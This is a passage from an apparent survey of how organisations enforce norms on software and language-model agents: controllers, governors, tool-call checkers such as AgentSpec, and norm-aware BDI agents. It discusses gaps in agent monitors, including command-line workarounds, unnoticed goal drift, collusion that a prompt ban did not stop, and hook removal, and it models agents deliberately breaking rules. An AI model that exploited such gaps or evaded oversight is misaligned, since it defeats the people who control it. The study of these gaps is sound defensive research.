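| Event | Rule | Hospital's control state | Clinic's control state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | budget(0) | budget(0) |
| Regulator sends giveBudget(3) to the hospital | R1 | budget(0) | budget(0) |
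| The grant arrives | R3 | budget(3) | budget(0) |
| Hospital sends moveBudget(1) to the clinic | R2 | budget(2) | budget(0) |
| The unit arrives as giveBudget(1) | R3 | budget(2) | budget(1) |
| Hospital sends a first query | R4 | budget(1) | budget(1) |
| Hospital sends a second query | R4 | budget(0) | budget(1) |
| Hospital sends a third query | None applies | budget(0) | budget(1) |

The third query fails because R4 requires a budget above zero and no other rule covers the query, so the ruling is empty. The hospital's agent gets no explanation, although the designer could add a rule that sends one. The agent also cannot grant itself more units. If it sent giveBudget(100), its controller would look for role(regulator) in its control state and not find it. R2 also requires that v not be negative. Otherwise, the hospital could take the clinic's last unit by "giving" it −1. The regulator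 can send negative amounts to withdraw a budget.

Minsky and Ungureanu improve the law in two ways. If the network fails while a unit is on its way to the clinic, the unit disappears, so they add a rule that restores it to the sender when the exception event occurs. They also reclaim units that clients hold but don't use. Whenever units arrive, the recipient's controller sets an obligation that falls due in ten seconds, and each query resets the clock. If the clinic's agent sends no query in that time, its controller sets its budget to zero and sends the unit to the regulator.

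They call this an enforced obligation. It works even if the clinic's agent has crashed, because the budget is only a number stored in the controller.

### Joining with or without a secretary

Minsky and Ungureanu concentrate on explicit groups, in which an agent called the secretary keeps the law, the list of members and the control state that each new member starts with. To join, an agent first obtains a controller that can enforce any well-formed law, either from a server that lists controllers or on its own machine. It then asks the secretary to connect it. The secretary may check the agent's password and the controller's certificate before loading the law and the starting control state into the controller. A new client of the price database would get budget(0). From then on, the secretary helps members find each other's addresses but doesn't handle their messages.

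An implicit group has no secretary, the central server that keeps track of membership. Anyone who operates under the law is a member, and two members can communicate if they know each other's addresses, even if nobody knows the full membership. Ao, Minsky and Nguyen later added support for such groups because a secretary can slow a large group down, and the group fails if the secretary does. They consider a secretary necessary only where every member must know who all the others are. The operators of a marketplace would probably want one anyway, since they have to know who owes the marketplace money and who has been expelled.

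### Why the rules are local

In the budget example, the hospital's controller never needed information from another controller. The same is true of every law of this kind, because Minsky and Ungureanu impose three restrictions. The law regulates only events at individual agents. The ruling depends only on the event and that agent's control state. The operations in the ruling all take place at that agent's controller. The law still binds the whole group, since every controller has the same text.

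Some limits that seem to need a central authority can also take this form. A limit of 1,000 database queries a day depends on what all the clients do, so no single controller could apply it. But if the regulator issues 1,000 units for the day, each controller only has to check its own client's budget.

The usual alternative is a central coordinator that receives every message and decides what to do with it. Minsky and Ungureanu compare the two by relative overhead, which is the extra time a message takes under regulation divided by the time it would take without. They assume that a message takes 100 milliseconds over a wide-area network and 0.1 within one machine, and that a controller needs 1 millisecond for each ruling. If both agents have controllers on their own machines, the overhead is

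(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.1) / 100 ≈ 0.02

With a central coordinator, the relative overhead is about 1, because each message makes two long journeys instead of one. Within a local network, where a message takes 5 milliseconds, the overhead is 0.4 with controllers and 1.4 with a central coordinator. The coordinator also becomes congested at about 500 messages a second for the whole group, while n controllers can handle 500n if the traffic is evenly spread. With separate controllers, an agent that sends too many messages mostly slows itself down.

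These figures are mostly calculated from assumed timings. The prototype took 3.5 milliseconds to make a ruling instead of the assumed 1, and Minsky and Ungureanu assumed that a coordinator takes twice as long as a controller to decide. More seriously, an agent's owner can tamper with a controller that runs on the owner's machine. If trusted third parties run the controllers at remote sites, the overhead rises to 2, twice that of the coordinator. The overhead of 0.02 therefore applies to groups that worry more about mistakes than about cheating.

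A marketplace is in a better position than this suggests, because most of the messages it wants to control are sent to it. It could run the controllers next to its database, where the hospital's query has to go anyway. By the same formula, the overhead would then be about 0.01. The marketplace could also add controllers as traffic grew.

If a rule depends on every agent's behaviour, the law can send all messages to one coordinating agent. Law-governed interaction can therefore express any policy that a central coordinator can, but it loses most of its speed advantage when messages have to go through one agent.

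### Governors and artifacts

Electronic institutions, which divide their activity into scenes such as an auction, use a controller called a governor. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes the platform that runs these institutions. The platform interprets a specification file, so a designer can change an institution's rules by loading a new file. Each agent has one governor and can communicate only with that governor. The governors stand between the agents and several managers. One manager admits agents and starts scenes, others control movement between scenes, and each running scene has its own manager.

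When an agent makes a bid, its governor passes the bid to the scene manager, which checks it against the scene's protocol and what has happened in the scene so far. If the bid is valid, the manager updates the scene and sends the bid to the other agents through their governors. If the bid is invalid, the bidder's governor reports the failure to the bidder. In one demonstration, a buyer called BIGWire submitted a bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the bid, and BIGWire's governor reported the rejection to BIGWire.

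The scene manager can apply rules that a purely local controller cannot. In the same auction, for instance, the designer can specify that buyers may accept only the lowest offer. A local controller could not check this because its own agent's control state does not include the other sellers' offers. AMELI needs a central check in every scene to use this extra information, but the work is divided by scene, so one busy auction need not delay another.

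Governors also track obligations. They split each norm into two rules, one that adds an obligation when the agent does something that triggers it, and one that removes the obligation when the agent fulfils it. When a buyer accepts an offer, for example, its governor tells it that it is now obliged to pay. The buyer can ask for a list of its obligations at any time. Such a list would be useful to a language-model agent, which might otherwise start a new session with no record of them.

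Boissier and Hübner object that platforms of this sort put agents under the control of software that the agents have no part in managing. They instead designed organisational artifacts that agents use as tools. An agent takes a role, for example, by operating the group's artifact. The artifacts block some violations of a MOISE+ specification and track the rest. They display unfulfilled norms, and other agents decide how to respond. Agents can also create, connect and replace artifacts while the system is running.

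This gives agents more say in the organisation, but an artifact can block only what agents do through it. A designer can let it block more by connecting it to the artifacts that control access to resources, such as a database. The arrangement seems attractive for a team with common goals. It would need more care in a marketplace, because a buyer that could replace the artifact tracking its debts would have an obvious reason to do so.

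### Rule checkers for language-model agents

A language-model agent mostly acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "transfer money" that other software runs for it. A checker can sit between the model and its tools and examine each call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing the rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation, so that the user can stop the transfer if the agent has picked the wrong Bob.

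AgentSpec can enforce a rule in four general ways: stop the task, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the model that it has broken a rule so that it plans something else. It connects to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and can intervene before an action, after the agent receives the result, and when the agent finishes.

AgentSpec's trigger, check and enforcement correspond closely to Minsky and Ungureanu's event, control state and ruling. However, AgentSpec runs inside the software that operates the agent. The hospital could use it to restrain its own purchasing agent, but the marketplace cannot tell whether it has. To get the same protection, the marketplace would have to check requests when they reach its own servers.

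Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran computer code in response to 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs that the agent tried to run, or 91 per cent, excluding two categories in which its code did not contain the intended flaw. The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out 78.57 per cent of the hazardous tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, though its success on safe tasks also fell, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The third, a self-driving car, obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating the rules took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the code agent needed about 25 seconds for a task.

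These results are good, but they apply to risks known in advance, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks they were about to test. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the examples, and those rules caught 87.26 per cent of the risky code in the rest. Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

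Newer checkers can take more into account. The one in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) suspends each tool call, works out what state the call would lead to, and either lets it run or blocks it and tells the agent why. *Agentao* (2026) allows a call, denies it or refers it to a person, and it runs some safety checks before the ordinary rules so that no general permission can override them. FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), follows information from one agent to another, so a rule about a confidential file can still apply after the first agent has passed the contents on. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that one such checker, PCAS, raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent across several leading models.

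How well such rules work depends on the tools the agent has. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule that forbids an agent to upload a file that it copied from a confidential one and has not since rewritten. The checker has to remember earlier actions, which is easy if the agent copies files with a dedicated tool that states the source and destination. If the agent has a general command line instead, the checker receives only a string of text, and because there are many ways to copy a file from a command line, it can apply the rule only approximately. An organisation can make its rules easier to enforce by offering agents a few specific tools. A marketplace whose only tools are "bid", "pay" and "cancel" has much less to interpret than one that gives agents open-ended access.

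Other failures do not show up in any single call. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) studied failures such as an agent drifting out of its role or rewriting its goal. It replayed recorded agent runs through AgentSpec with three default rules, covering file deletion, sending data out and access to system files. These rules do not target such failures, and it is hard to see what would trigger a better rule, since each step may be harmless.

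### What blocking cannot achieve

Even a controller that sees every action and judges it correctly cannot enforce every rule. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a checker that must decide before each irreversible action and must never interfere with an agent that complies. Such a checker can enforce roughly those rules for which every violation happens at a definite point that it can recognise from what has happened so far. Examples are a daily limit on transfers and a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. The checker cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because if it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

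An organisation can sometimes avoid this problem by making the action reversible. The marketplace could hold the buyer's money and release it to the seller only when the confirmation arrives. The checker would then delay a payment, which is not possible with Ray's irreversible actions.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, reached a similar conclusion about duties. They model the controller as a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states it will permit. Ideally the guard prevents every violation, permits all compliant behaviour and always leaves at least one way forward. No guard can do this exactly for a buyer who has a duty to pay but no deadline. If the guard always lets the buyer wait one more step, the buyer can wait forever. If it makes the buyer pay by, say, the third step, it rules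 out paying at the fourth, which would have been legal.

A deadline solves the formal problem, because at the last moment the guard can forbid everything except payment. But real agents can usually also do nothing, and a controller cannot forbid that. It can at most act in the agent's place, for example by returning an unused budget.

Prohibitions raise a different difficulty, because an agent may make a violation unavoidable long before it happens. Alechina and colleagues illustrate this with a six-state system in which one path from the first state leads through two acceptable states to a forbidden one, while the other path stays acceptable forever. If the marketplace sells vaccines and requires them to stay cold, for example, a seller's agent might load a batch into either an ordinary van or a refrigerated one. In the ordinary van, the vaccine is still cold after loading and when the van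 leaves, but it is warm by the next step.

| How far the controller looks ahead | What happens |
|---|---|
| Three steps | It foresees the warm vaccine and refuses the ordinary van |
| Two steps | It permits the ordinary van, then finds that every next step breaks the rule |

Three steps are enough here, but the number can grow with the system. For some rules, the controller may have to look as far ahead as the longest path that never repeats a state. For simpler rules such as this one, the designer can instead compute in advance a list of all the states from which a violation is unavoidable, including "loaded into an ordinary van". The controller then needs to look only one step ahead, refusing any action that leads to a state on the list.

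Both methods require a complete model of what the agents and their surroundings can do. A designer can write one for an auction with a fixed protocol. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent with a web browser, so a controller for that agent will sometimes allow the first step towards a harm and then be unable to prevent it.

Blocking an agent's commands does not guarantee the physical result. If a building has to keep a flat above 18 degrees, a controller can refuse an agent's request to turn down the heating, but the flat may still get too cold because somebody has left a window open. The controller's predictions may also be wrong, because they rely on a simplified model of the building. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* therefore calls for two further safeguards. A tested fallback, such as an ordinary thermostat, must take over after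 a refusal, and sensors must keep monitoring the temperature after an approval.

Agents also often share physical limits. Suppose a building's electricity supply can support two more car chargers and ten agents each ask to start one. A controller that considers each request separately will approve the first two and refuse the rest, so agents learn to ask early, even for power they may not need. Preventing this requires a rule for dividing the supply, such as budgets like those for the price database, though somebody would still have to decide who gets how much.

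### Justified violations

A common objection to blocking is that some violations are justified, because rules are written in advance for typical cases. Suppose the hospital's agent has used up its queries on the day a manufacturer recalls a batch of contaminated gloves, and urgently needs another supplier. The controller would discard its next query under the budget law. If the marketplace had left the violation possible and charged for it afterwards, the hospital could have sent the query and paid. Blocking may also hide a bad rule, unless somebody reads the record of refused requests.

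The AgentSpec experiments give some idea of how often rules flag harmless actions. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm. In four categories, including system monitoring, they let every flagged program run. If the rules had stopped the agent without this inspection, it would have lost all 58. Ray found a larger loss with a checker that used a small language model to judge each call. It blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the agent's success at its tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. With a more lenient checker, which blocked 12 per cent, success fell only to 24.3 per cent.

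Precise rules can avoid much of this loss. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short programs compared each tool call with database records, and they improved both safety and task success. The test scored the final state of the records, so blocking an action that broke the policy could also prevent a wrong result. The harmless programs and the ban on pouring are therefore partly a reason to write better rules.

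The contaminated gloves are a harder case, because there the rule is precise and works as intended. But if agents could break rules whenever they judged it justified, mistaken or dishonest agents would do so too. The marketplace cannot inspect the reasoning of the hospital's agent, which might consider saving money on a box of pens sufficient justification.

The organisation can also refer doubtful cases to a person, as AgentSpec and Agentao allow. This still allows justified violations, but it is slow and works only if somebody is available to answer. A quicker option is to write the exception into the law. Minsky and Ungureanu's operations would be enough for a rule that forwards a query marked "urgent" even when the budget is zero, reports it to the regulator and deducts five units from the next grant. The hospital could then decide whether the recall was worth five units, and the regulator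 would find out if every query was marked urgent.

Such an exception makes sense when the organisation can put a price on the violation and collect it later, but not when the violation is the sale of a restricted medicine to an unlicensed buyer.

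## Rule-following abilities placed inside the agent

A controller can stop an agent's message only after the agent has decided to send it. An agent that can recognise a rule might decide differently, or take the rule into account when planning. It could also follow rules about work that produces no messages for a controller to check. But someone has to build this ability into the agent, and the organisation usually neither wrote the agent nor runs it.

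### A monitor inside each television station

*How to Concretize Norms in NMAS?*, by Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues, uses the example of agents that run Australian television stations. Each agent chooses and screens programmes without dealing with other agents, so a controller that reads messages would have little to check. The paper combines two systems. DynaCROM identifies the norms that currently apply to an agent, and SCAAR, a tool for generating self-monitoring agents, makes the agent follow them.

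DynaCROM starts from a general norm, such as that every programme must carry an age rating, and a description of how stations, companies, places and public bodies are related. The rating norm belongs to the national media authority, and DynaCROM's rules pass it on to the government, then to the country, its states and cities, and finally to every station there. The permitted ratings come from the company that owns the station. DynaCROM informs an agent at GTV, a Melbourne station owned by Nine, that it must choose between "15 and up" and "18 and up". At a station owned by ABC, the choices are 12, 14 and 18. If Nine adds a rating for 13, its stations receive the new list the next time DynaCROM runs, without a restart.

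SCAAR places a piece of code called a control hook before or after each regulated action. When GTV's agent is about to screen a film, the hook starts an enforcement core inside the agent, and the core compares the film's rating with the list. If the hook comes before the action, the core can block the screening and report the attempt to DynaCROM, but if it comes after, the core can only report. The designer can therefore choose between regimentation and detection, as with an outside controller.

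The core checks only part of what the norm requires. It confirms that the rating is on the station's list, but not that it suits the film, so a film that only adults should watch would pass with "15 and up". The core also accepts only exact matches. Another norm requires foreign programmes on Nine's stations to have English subtitles, and an agent that described the subtitles as "English language" instead of "English" would fail the check. Felicíssimo and colleagues suggest connecting a thesaurus for such cases.

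Felicíssimo and colleagues assume that outside developers write the agents and that the organisation cannot read the code. The organisation publishes the names of the methods that an agent must have, such as one for screening a programme, and the developers write the code for them. An agent that wants current norms takes in DynaCROM "spontaneously". SCAAR, which monitors the agent, comes with it, because DynaCROM replaces the headers of the regulated methods with versions that contain hooks. This arrangement avoids most of the messages that an agent in an electronic institution exchanges with its governor. However, a developer who wanted only the norms might find a way to remove the hooks. Felicíssimo and colleagues do not consider malfunctioning enforcers.

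### Acting on an unfamiliar norm

SCAAR can stop an action, but it does not help an agent work out how to do something new that a norm requires. *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) tackled this with N-Jason, which extends the BDI agent programming language Jason. A Jason programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with an event that triggers it (often a new goal), a condition under which it applies, and a list of steps. The agent normally ignores a norm that no plan mentions.

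N-Jason looks at what the norm asks for. Suppose the office-supplies marketplace introduces a duty to confirm deliveries, and the hospital's purchasing agent is a Jason program. The marketplace sends it:

obl(confirm_delivery(318), Wednesday noon, 5)

The 5 indicates how serious a violation would be, and N-Jason treats it as a priority. The hospital's programmer never wrote a plan for this obligation. N-Jason extracts confirm_delivery(318) and searches the library for any plan with that goal. If the programmer once wrote one for the hospital's own warehouse, the norm becomes an event that the agent must handle, and N-Jason then picks a version of the plan that applies in the current situation.

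Next comes the schedule. The agent keeps a plan only if it can finish it in time:

next start + time needed − time already spent ≤ deadline

If the agent can start at 11:30 on Wednesday and a confirmation takes ten minutes, the agent keeps the plan. Prohibitions go on a separate list. The agent drops any intended action on this list unless the intention has a higher priority than the prohibition.

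This works only if the agent already has a relevant plan, which N-Jason finds by matching terms. If the hospital's programmer had called the goal "acknowledge_receipt", the agent would miss the norm despite being able to follow it. The marketplace and the developers therefore need a common vocabulary, much as DynaCROM's agents do.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's behaviour may surprise its own programmer. This could be a serious problem for the hospital, because a message from outside can now trigger plans that the hospital wrote for internal use. N-Jason does not check who issued a norm before acting on it, so a hospital using it would want to add a list of recognised authorities, like the one in López y López and colleagues' model.

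### Goals, deadlines and sanctions

In an early design by Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck, the agent acts on the rules it accepts without considering whether to break them. When it accepts an obligation, it gains a goal, and when it accepts a prohibition, it suppresses the plans that would break it. For example, a buyer would adopt the goal of paying whenever it won an auction. If the marketplace banned bids from buyers in debt, the buyer would set aside its bidding plans until it had paid.

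Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, object that such designs restrict an agent more than the norms require. In their example, when the emergency level in a high-risk area rises to medium, an agent plans to close the area, evacuate people to another area and send traffic through a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the traffic to go through a nearby area, numbered one to three higher than the closed one. Suppose the emergency is in area 2 and area 3 is also unsafe. An agent that suppressed the whole plan could not evacuate anybody. Nu-BDI keeps the plan and marks only the versions that break a norm, such as evacuating people to area 3, so the agent can still take them to area 4. If no compliant version would achieve the goal, the agent can consider versions that selectively violate norms.

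*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a language that turns each obligation into a goal with a deadline. The goal's priority depends on the importance assigned to avoiding the sanction, because the agent assigns no value to meeting an obligation for its own sake. Prohibitions get priorities in the same way. The agent then goes through its possible plans from highest to lowest priority, adding each to its schedule if it still fits and breaks no higher-priority prohibition.

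They illustrate this with an agent that reviews papers for conferences. Suppose that at noon it has a three-hour conference review due at 17:00 and a two-hour workshop review due at 18:00. It can finish both by 17:00. Then a family emergency, which has priority over both reviews, occupies it until 14:00. It can still finish the conference review by 17:00, but the workshop review would not be ready until 19:00. The agent drops the workshop review and accepts being blacklisted by the workshop. This is a deliberate violation, and most people would probably make the same choice.

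The owner decides the agent's order of priorities. A "social" agent puts all its obligations above its own goals, while a "selfish" agent does the reverse and may, at worst, incur every available sanction.

The agent never adds priorities together. One conference review outranks any number of workshop reviews, even if the agent could have finished ten of them in the same time. Alechina and colleagues accept this to keep the calculation fast. Finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, whereas N-2APL's method takes time that grows at most with the square of the number of plans. However, this method can produce a poor schedule. If three plans are equally important, and the agent can do either the first alone or both of the others, it may choose the first. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance how long each plan takes, which is more realistic for a bank transfer than for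 a review.

An N-2APL agent abandons an obligation once it can no longer meet the deadline, because the sanction will follow anyway. If the school's agent could not pay by 10:00 on Tuesday, it would lose its £50 deposit and never send the money. A marketplace that still wanted late payments would have to give the agent a new reason to make them, such as a second obligation with a later deadline and a larger penalty.

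### Whether to buy a ticket

*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that programmers can use with existing BDI languages. In its example, an agent has to get to work and can walk if the distance is short, use a ride-sharing service, drive if it has a car, or take public transport. One norm applies, written in the five-part ADICO grammar: a passenger must have a valid ticket when riding public transport, or else pay a fine.

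The programmer first turns the norm into a goal with three possible plans:

```
Ticket norm
  passenger      -> do nothing    (fine, loss of reputation)
  passenger      -> buy a ticket  (ticket price)
  not passenger  -> do nothing
```

"Passenger" here means somebody who has to pay, so the last plan covers people who don't, such as small children. The agent can knowingly choose the plan that breaks the norm, as it can any other.

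The second step is to link the agent's existing plans to this new goal, at a point where the agent can still comply. If the transport company sells tickets online, the link can go at the start of the public-transport plan. If it sells them only at the station, the link has to come after the agent arrives there and before it boards.

In the third step, the programmer describes each option by the properties that matter to the choice. Winikoff and colleagues call these properties valuings. In their program, the costs are small numbers that show only relative size.

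| Option | Speed | Cost | Sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Slow | 0 | Yes |
| Ride-sharing | Fast | 3 | No |
| Drive | Fast | 2 | No |
| Public transport with a ticket | Medium | 1 | Yes |
| Public transport without a ticket | Medium | 1.5 | Yes |

The 1.5 is the agent's estimate of what the fine will cost it, given the chance of being caught. These costs also count towards the total for the public-transport plan, which would look free without the norm.

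Finally, the agent compares the options while it is running. It prefers the faster one, and if two are equally fast, the cheaper one. An agent that values sustainability treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so it ranks public transport as equal to driving in speed. The agent also multiplies the ticket price by a factor *a*, which represents its attitude to spending on a public good. If *a* is below 1, the agent treats the ticket as cheaper than it is.

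| Agent (the distance is too far to walk) | *a* | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Has a car, does not value sustainability | Any | Drives |
| Has no car, does not value sustainability | Any | Uses ride-sharing |
| Values sustainability, needs no ticket | Any | Takes public transport |
| Values sustainability | 0.5 | Buys a ticket, because 0.5 is less than 1.5 |
| Values sustainability | 2 | Travels without a ticket, because 1.5 is less than 2 |
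| Values sustainability, has a car that is very cheap to run | 1 | Drives |

In the last case, the agent drives because driving costs less than either the ticket or the expected fine. It would have taken public transport if it had not known about the norm. The norm therefore changed the agent's plan without making it buy a ticket, which may not be what the transport company intended.

The description of ticketless travel includes a loss of reputation, but this loss never affects the decision because the example's preferences compare only speed and cost. A programmer who wanted the agent to take its reputation into account would have to add a preference for that.

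Winikoff and colleagues show that the programmer can change the norms without rewriting the rest of the agent. To exempt children under five, the programmer edits the definition of a passenger. Requiring people with cheaper tickets to carry proof that they qualify takes a new set of four plans, because they can break the norm either by having no ticket or by having a cheap ticket without the proof. In another variation, a norm limits how often the agent may work from home each week. The agent has reached the limit, so it sets out for the office. When the journey fails and it is about to miss a meeting, it works from home and breaks the norm.

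They also compare their method with earlier ones, including two not mentioned so far, NBDI (another extended BDI design) and JaCaMo, which connects Jason agents to the organisation model MOISE. In a separate line of work, agents exchange commitments like those in Singh's work.

| System | Adds steps in order to comply | Can break a norm knowingly | Takes norms into account when choosing a plan | Works on an unmodified BDI platform |
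|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck | No | No | Only by suppressing plans | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nu-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ticket method, in the bottom row, does best partly because its designers chose the columns. A column for deadlines would favour N-2APL and N-Jason, since the ticket method does not schedule anything. The "no" for Meneguzzi and Luck in the first column also seems strict, since their agents adopt new goals to comply. The distinction is presumably that the ticket method adds a step while the agent pursues a goal it already had. JaCaMo gets a "yes" for knowing violations, although it only notifies an agent of its obligations and leaves the programmer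 to write any reasoning about them. Still, the last column matters in practice, because developers are more likely to add norms to a language they already use than to adopt a new one. Winikoff and colleagues have tried the ticket method only on small examples and have not yet measured how much it slows an agent down.

With this method, the programmer forbids an action, such as making phone calls on the train, by replacing every phone call in the agent's plans with a link to the norm. Forbidding a condition, such as being on a train without a ticket, is harder because the agent has to predict whether a plan will bring that condition about, and BDI platforms do not look ahead in this way. An outside controller also has to look ahead to enforce some prohibitions. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the condition, so that an agent without a ticket must not board.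 They say this often works but isn't equivalent to forbidding the condition. For example, an agent could board with a valid ticket that expires before it gets off.

### Language-model agents

An operator can give a language-model agent a norm by writing it into the prompt, or the company that makes the model can train the model to follow it. Neither method requires a programmer to build a tree of plans. With both, the model first has to recognise when the norm applies and whether somebody has broken it.

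*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested this on five models that accept both text and images: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and LLaMA-4 Maverick. It used 30 stories, six for each of five everyday norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. In two of the six, someone obeyed the norm, with or without praise. In three, someone broke it and got no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolded both the offender and the people who had watched and said nothing. GPT-4o wrote the stories and turned each into a four-panel comic strip.

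The models answered eight questions about each story and comic strip. They had to name the norm and the person it applied to, then answer "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether anyone had scolded the offender. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers. Outside evaluators, who checked two of the five norms, gave the same answers at least 95 per cent of the time.

| | Text | Comic strips |
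|---|---|---|
| Average of the five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |
| GPT-4o (best) | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick (worst) | 92% | 76.66% |

The hardest stories were those in which a bystander scolded people for failing to react. Median accuracy on these stories, for text and images together, was 75 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent for ordinary violations. Organisations also use norms against failing to react. The marketplace needs such a norm to penalise its payments office for failing to take a deposit.

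These scores are less impressive than they look, because few of the possible reactions occur in any one story, so most of the correct answers were "no". Based on the design of the six versions, answering "no" to every yes-or-no question would be right about 69 per cent of the time. However, all five models are well behind those available at the end of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. A larger limitation is that the models were judging other people's behaviour in short, clear stories, and had no goal of their own that the norm would have obstructed.

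*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that write and test software alongside people and combine a language model with the older BDI structure. Each agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, and uses a language model for what they don't cover, such as whether a feature is feasible or what code to write. It also stores norms explicitly, such as one that obliges a testing agent to check new code for privacy leaks once a coding agent has finished it.

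A part of the agent called the normative reasoner would check for violations when the agent adopts goals, chooses plans and acts. If a coding agent adopted a goal that involved storing what users type, in breach of a privacy norm, the reasoner would reject or revise the goal. If one of the agent's possible plans for building a login system put secret keys directly into the code, the reasoner would remove that plan. If a badly configured program still recorded users' internet addresses, the reasoner would detect this while the agent was running and have the addresses deleted. An outside controller might detect only this last violation, after the damage had begun.

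The agents would also turn ordinary language into norms. When a human team leader promises to review some code within 24 hours, the agent records a commitment from the leader to the coding agent. If the leader misses the deadline, the system can create a new commitment, for instance by passing the review to somebody else. The norm therefore depends on how the model interprets a casual remark. By December 2025 Dam and colleagues had built the core of a single agent, but had not yet implemented normative reasoning among several agents or run the experiments.

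### Norms taught in training

Training has a wider effect than a prompt because it changes the model itself, and so every agent that uses it. Several companies have written documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from use. *Claude's Constitution* is central to how Anthropic trains its Claude models, though Anthropic warns in it that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

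Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public comment on 14 September 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters in an interview that it was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

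THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) gives the main rules of the draft. Human control ranks above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That last rule would be useful to a marketplace if it also covered the rules of organisations the model visits. A purchasing agent that could not obtain a second signature would then let the purchase fall through rather than look for a way to pay without one. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

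The code is also limited to Microsoft's own models and does not bind the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A hospital could therefore run its purchasing agent on Microsoft's computers with a model that the code does not cover, and the marketplace might not know which company's model the agent was using.

The marketplace also cannot use training to impose its own rules. A model's developer is unlikely to teach it one marketplace's payment deadline, and the deadline may change next week. Training can at most give the model a general disposition, such as keeping agreements or respecting a site's terms. The marketplace then has to supply the particular terms in text and hope that the operator passes them on to the model.

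### Consent and motive

An organisation can install any of these abilities in agents that it builds itself, as eBay could with its bidding program. To install them in other agents, it needs the owner's consent. It could admit only norm-aware agents, but a developer could remove the required software after the entrance test.

Owners do have some reason to agree. The hospital would rather its agent knew about the payment deadline than lost a deposit through ignorance. It has less reason to let the marketplace block the agent's actions, and even less to put the marketplace's obligations above its own goals. In N-2APL's terms, the marketplace would like every visitor to be social, while an owner may well prefer a selfish agent that complies when doing so serves its own goals. DynaCROM gets around this by tying the information to the monitor, but that works only as long as developers cannot get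 the information elsewhere, as they can when a marketplace publishes its terms.

Even an owner who wants an agent to comply cannot guarantee it by making sure the agent understands the rules. The passenger with an *a* of 2 could name the ticket norm, say whom it applies to and predict the fine, and it would still board without a ticket. A programmer can change the value of *a*, but a language-model agent has no such number to change. Repeating the rule may not help either. In one experiment, described in the section on penalties, a ban that appeared only in the prompt did not prevent collusion.

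This is a reason not to rely on the agent's judgement where a single violation would do serious harm. For smaller matters, an agent that breaks rules deliberately is easier to deal with than one that doesn't know them. A passenger program that doesn't know the ticket norm will ride for free whatever the fine is. The passenger with an *a* of 2 and no car would start buying tickets if the expected cost of the fine rose from 1.5 to more than 2. The transport company could achieve this by raising the fine or checking more tickets, provided the agent noticed the change.

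## Detecting violations and judging reports

An organisation that leaves violations possible needs a monitor, a program or person that observes what agents do and compares it with the norms. A monitor can miss a violation or accuse an agent that has complied. Checking more tickets, for example, helps a transport company only if its inspectors can tell who has a valid one. When a monitor relies on reports from other agents, some of those agents may be lying.

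### What a monitor has to observe

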